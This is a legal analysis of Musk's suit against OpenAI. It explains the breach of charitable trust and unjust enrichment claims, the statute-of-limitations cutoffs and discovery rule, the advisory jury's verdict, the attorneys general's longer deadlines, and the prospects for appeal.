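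To argue breach, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. He argued that insiders had profited from this. Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion and Sutskever's $7 billion. Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that had since made deals with OpenAI, including Helion Energy and Cerebras.

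OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given without conditions, so there was no trust to breach. They said he wanted control of the company, stopped funding it when the other founders refused, and sued only after it had succeeded and he had started a competitor. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. The stake's value is a good answer to the charge that someone stole a charity's money, but it does not address a donor's claim that he gave the money for open-source research. Microsoft said it had checked before investing and found no conditions on Musk's gifts.

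The jury instructions on this issue were less favourable to Musk than the January ruling. In that ruling, Gonzalez Rogers relied on the example of a gift "to support medical research". Her example for the jurors was a gift for research "on a particular disease", according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. The terms Musk alleged, that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, are closer to the broader example from January.

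### What the judge kept out

The mission is about making AGI safe and beneficial, but the jurors heard little about safety. Musk's expert on the subject was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed him to testify that AI is a transformative technology, that it poses substantial risks unless people learn to control it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. He had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without adopting them, and she thought they could unfairly prejudice the jury.

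The judge did not allow the word "extinction" during the trial, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. She repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about safety, and did not let the lawyers respond when jurors asked about it. She said a court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

This was reasonable for Musk's claims, which were mainly about profit and closed-source technology. But in a suit accusing the nonprofit's directors of neglecting the mission, a judge could hardly assess whether they were making AGI safe without hearing evidence about its dangers.

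The pretrial order also excluded the results of the reviews by the attorneys general. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had negotiated with both offices, but not what the offices had decided. Gonzalez Rogers noted that nobody from either office would be at the trial for Musk's lawyers to question, and that California's memorandum, by its own terms, did not affect other cases. She excluded the law firm WilmerHale's findings about Altman's dismissal for similar reasons. The verdict is therefore not a judgment on the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025.

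### Counting back from the filing date

Each claim has a cut-off date, found by counting its limitation period back from the day of filing. If Musk knew or should have known before that date that he had a claim, he sued too late. A separate date applies to Microsoft because Musk did not add it to the suit until November 2024.

| Claim | Defendants | Date sued | Period | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
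| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and the PBC | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Much of the evidence about what Musk knew is in Gonzalez Rogers's January order, which is on FindLaw. The next table shows when each claim against OpenAI would have expired if the period for suing had started with each event.

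| Event | Trust claim expires | Unjust enrichment claim expires | Was the August 2024 suit in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018: Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary | August 2021 | August 2020 | No |
| March 2019: OpenAI announces the subsidiary, after Altman sends Musk a draft | March 2022 | March 2021 | No |
| July 2019: Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | July 2022 | July 2021 | No |
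| September 2020: Musk says Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2023 | September 2022 | No |
| January 2023: Microsoft invests $10 billion | January 2026 | January 2025 | Yes, for both claims |

Musk did not reply to the draft terms of August 2018 or to the draft announcement. But he knew about the for-profit arm by the day of the announcement, when he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

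His remarks of September 2020 were more damaging. After Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open". If those remarks show that he had reason to suspect a breach, he filed the trust claim almost 11 months late and the unjust enrichment claim nearly two years late. Even his earlier suit in state court, filed in February 2024, would have missed the deadline for the trust claim by about five months.

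### The discovery rule and a change by degrees

A limitation period usually starts when the last element of the claim occurs, such as the harm. California's discovery rule postpones the start until the plaintiff discovers the claim or has reason to. The rule protects people from whom a defendant hid the facts, but it does not delay the start until they have proof.

*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) quotes the jury instruction. OpenAI had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before the cut-off date. Musk then had to show that, before that date, he did not know of facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect the harm and could not have discovered them with reasonable diligence.

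Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually. He testified that the terms he saw in 2018 did not worry him, because a company with capped profits could still serve the nonprofit's goal. His lawyers cited Altman's 2019 message playing down investors' hopes of profit. According to Subburam, Musk also testified that Altman texted him after his September 2020 remarks to reassure him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission as a nonprofit. His lawyers also complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about the caps and the 2019 transfer.

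On this account, Musk first understood what had happened when Microsoft made its third investment. Law360 puts this in late 2022, when he learned of the deal, and the January order puts it in 2023. His suit would have been on time for both claims under either date. Molo told the jury that this deal was a "horse of a different color". He had some basis for this, since the deal was five times as large as the previous one and gave Microsoft wider rights to the technology. According to Daily Journal, Musk's side also said the deal removed the caps on investors' profits, but that was wrong, because Microsoft's caps stayed in place until the recapitalisation.

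The argument has some force, because a donor should not have to sue at the first sign of commercial activity. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit was still in control and would receive everything above the caps.

But it fits one of his two alleged conditions better than the other. The condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit is vague enough that he could honestly have thought in 2020 that OpenAI was still keeping to it. The open-source condition is much clearer. An exclusive licence is hard to reconcile with open-source technology, and Musk publicly called the licence the opposite of open. His lawyers also argued that OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property out in 2019. Stressing how serious that transfer was made it harder for them to explain why nothing before August 2021 should have made him suspicious.

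OpenAI's lawyers had a similar difficulty, because they had to argue that Musk should have seen a breach years earlier while denying that there had been one. The law allows a defendant to argue both, since the jury only has to decide when the plaintiff had reason to suspect the wrong he alleges.

### The verdict

The verdict form had eight questions and put the deadline first, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jurors answered yes to Question 1, whether the trust claim was too late, and to Question 3, whether the unjust enrichment claim was too late. Under the form's instructions, they were then to skip all the other questions.

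The jurors started deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May and finished before 10:30. Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence on remedies, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately, ending the remedies phase, and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

The jurors did not vote on the claim against Microsoft, although some reports say they found in its favour. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because it depended on the trust claim. A vote would probably also have favoured Microsoft. The cut-off date for the claim against it was November 2021, three months later than for the trust claim, so if Musk had reason to suspect the breach before the earlier date, he also had reason to before the later one. He had named Microsoft in his remarks of September 2020.

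Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" and said it showed that Musk had held his claims back to use as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt was right that the jurors decided a disputed fact and rejected Musk's account of it. But they needed to find only that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue by the cut-off dates, and the verdict form had no question about why he had waited.

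The questions they skipped included whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, and whether Altman or Brockman had enriched himself unjustly. They also skipped two further defences, laches (an unreasonable delay that harms the other side) and unclean hands (misconduct by the plaintiff connected with the claim). OpenAI based its unclean hands defence on Musk's attempts to hire away its employees for a competing business.

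### Whether an attorney general has longer

Law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) write in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. The deadlines for private plaintiffs add to that difficulty. Few donors watch a charity closely enough to recognise a breach early, and those who do may, like Musk, lose because they wait too long to sue.

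California's attorney general has much longer. Section 12596 of the state's Government Code gives him ten years after a claim arises to sue a charitable corporation, its directors or anyone holding property in charitable trust, if he is enforcing the trust or recovering its property. Counting forward instead of back:

| Event | Musk's three years end | California's ten years end |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: OpenAI moves staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit | 2022, unless he discovered it later | 2029 |
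| January 2023: Microsoft invests $10 billion | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| October 2025: the recapitalisation | October 2028 | October 2035 |

The verdict does not bind the attorney general, who was not a party to Musk's suit. His deadline does not depend on what Musk knew, and under the *Queen of Angels* rule, the attorney general would not need to rely on Musk's gifts. The trial made useful evidence public, including Brockman's notes and sworn testimony from both sides' leaders.

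The main obstacle for California's attorney general is the memorandum he signed in 2025. To challenge the exchange itself, he would probably have to show that OpenAI gave him inaccurate or incomplete information. His promise not to object does not cover the 2019 transfer, but he has less than three years left to sue over it. His November 2026 complaint against OpenAI relies on other laws.

Delaware's deadline is less clear. Its courts often apply a three-year limit by analogy, as they did in the Moelis case. That limit would give the state until about October 2028 to challenge the recapitalisation. But a judge might be more lenient with a late suit by a public official on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries than with one by a stockholder.

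### Whether the recapitalisation started a new period

A private plaintiff might argue that the recapitalisation was a new breach with its own deadline. The California Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers cited in January for the general rules on when a limitations period starts. A customer who leased copiers said Canon had repeatedly overcharged him for years. The court let him sue over the recent charges, although it was too late to sue over the early ones.

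By that reasoning, a donor could sue over what the nonprofit gave up in October 2025, including its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns, but not over the 2019 transfer. This seems reasonable because the nonprofit still held that right until the 2025 exchange. OpenAI would reply that the exchange only continued a change everyone had known about since 2019, and that the lasting effects of an old wrong do not restart the deadline for suing. No court has decided which position is correct.

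Musk would face two more problems. First, a final judgment normally prevents the same parties from litigating the same dispute again. It generally does not cover later wrongs, and he filed his last complaint five months before the recapitalisation closed. But he also asked Gonzalez Rogers to undo the reorganisation, so OpenAI could argue that he had already had his chance to challenge it. Second, he would have to connect his gifts to what the nonprofit exchanged in 2025. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that it had spent his money years before. He might answer that the money paid for research that became the company's technology, but that connection would be hard to trace.

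A donor who had never sued would avoid the problem of the earlier judgment but would still have to prove specific terms. The deadline for suing over the recapitalisation would be October 2027 for unjust enrichment and October 2028 for breach of trust.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers said she would put the dismissal in a brief written ruling. The news coverage from May to July 2026 does not show whether she has issued it or whether Musk has filed his appeal.

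On appeal, the judge's ruling will matter more than the advisory jury's verdict. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to state her own findings of fact and conclusions of law, and the Ninth Circuit would review those. It would overturn her finding on what Musk knew only if that finding was clearly wrong, which is unlikely given the documents from 2018 to 2020.

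Musk would have a better chance arguing that the court made a legal error, for example in the instruction on the discovery rule. If the written ruling explained too little, the appeal judges might send the case back for fuller findings. Even if he won completely on the deadline, the trust claim would only return to the trial court, where he would still have to prove it.

He may also have to wait to appeal. A party that loses on some claims normally cannot appeal until the judge has decided the rest, unless she allows an earlier appeal. Molo said he expected to ask for that permission.

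The rest of the case includes seven antitrust claims, along with claims of unfair competition and false advertising. Musk's side alleges, among other things, that OpenAI and Microsoft restrained trade and discouraged investors from funding competitors. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and for interfering with its business prospects. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025).

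In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead to a hearing of the antitrust claims (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). The trial may have made those claims harder to win. Gonzalez Rogers said she had learned from it that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", according to MLex. A court could decide all the antitrust claims without considering whether the nonprofit has kept to its mission, because antitrust law protects competition, not a charity's purpose.
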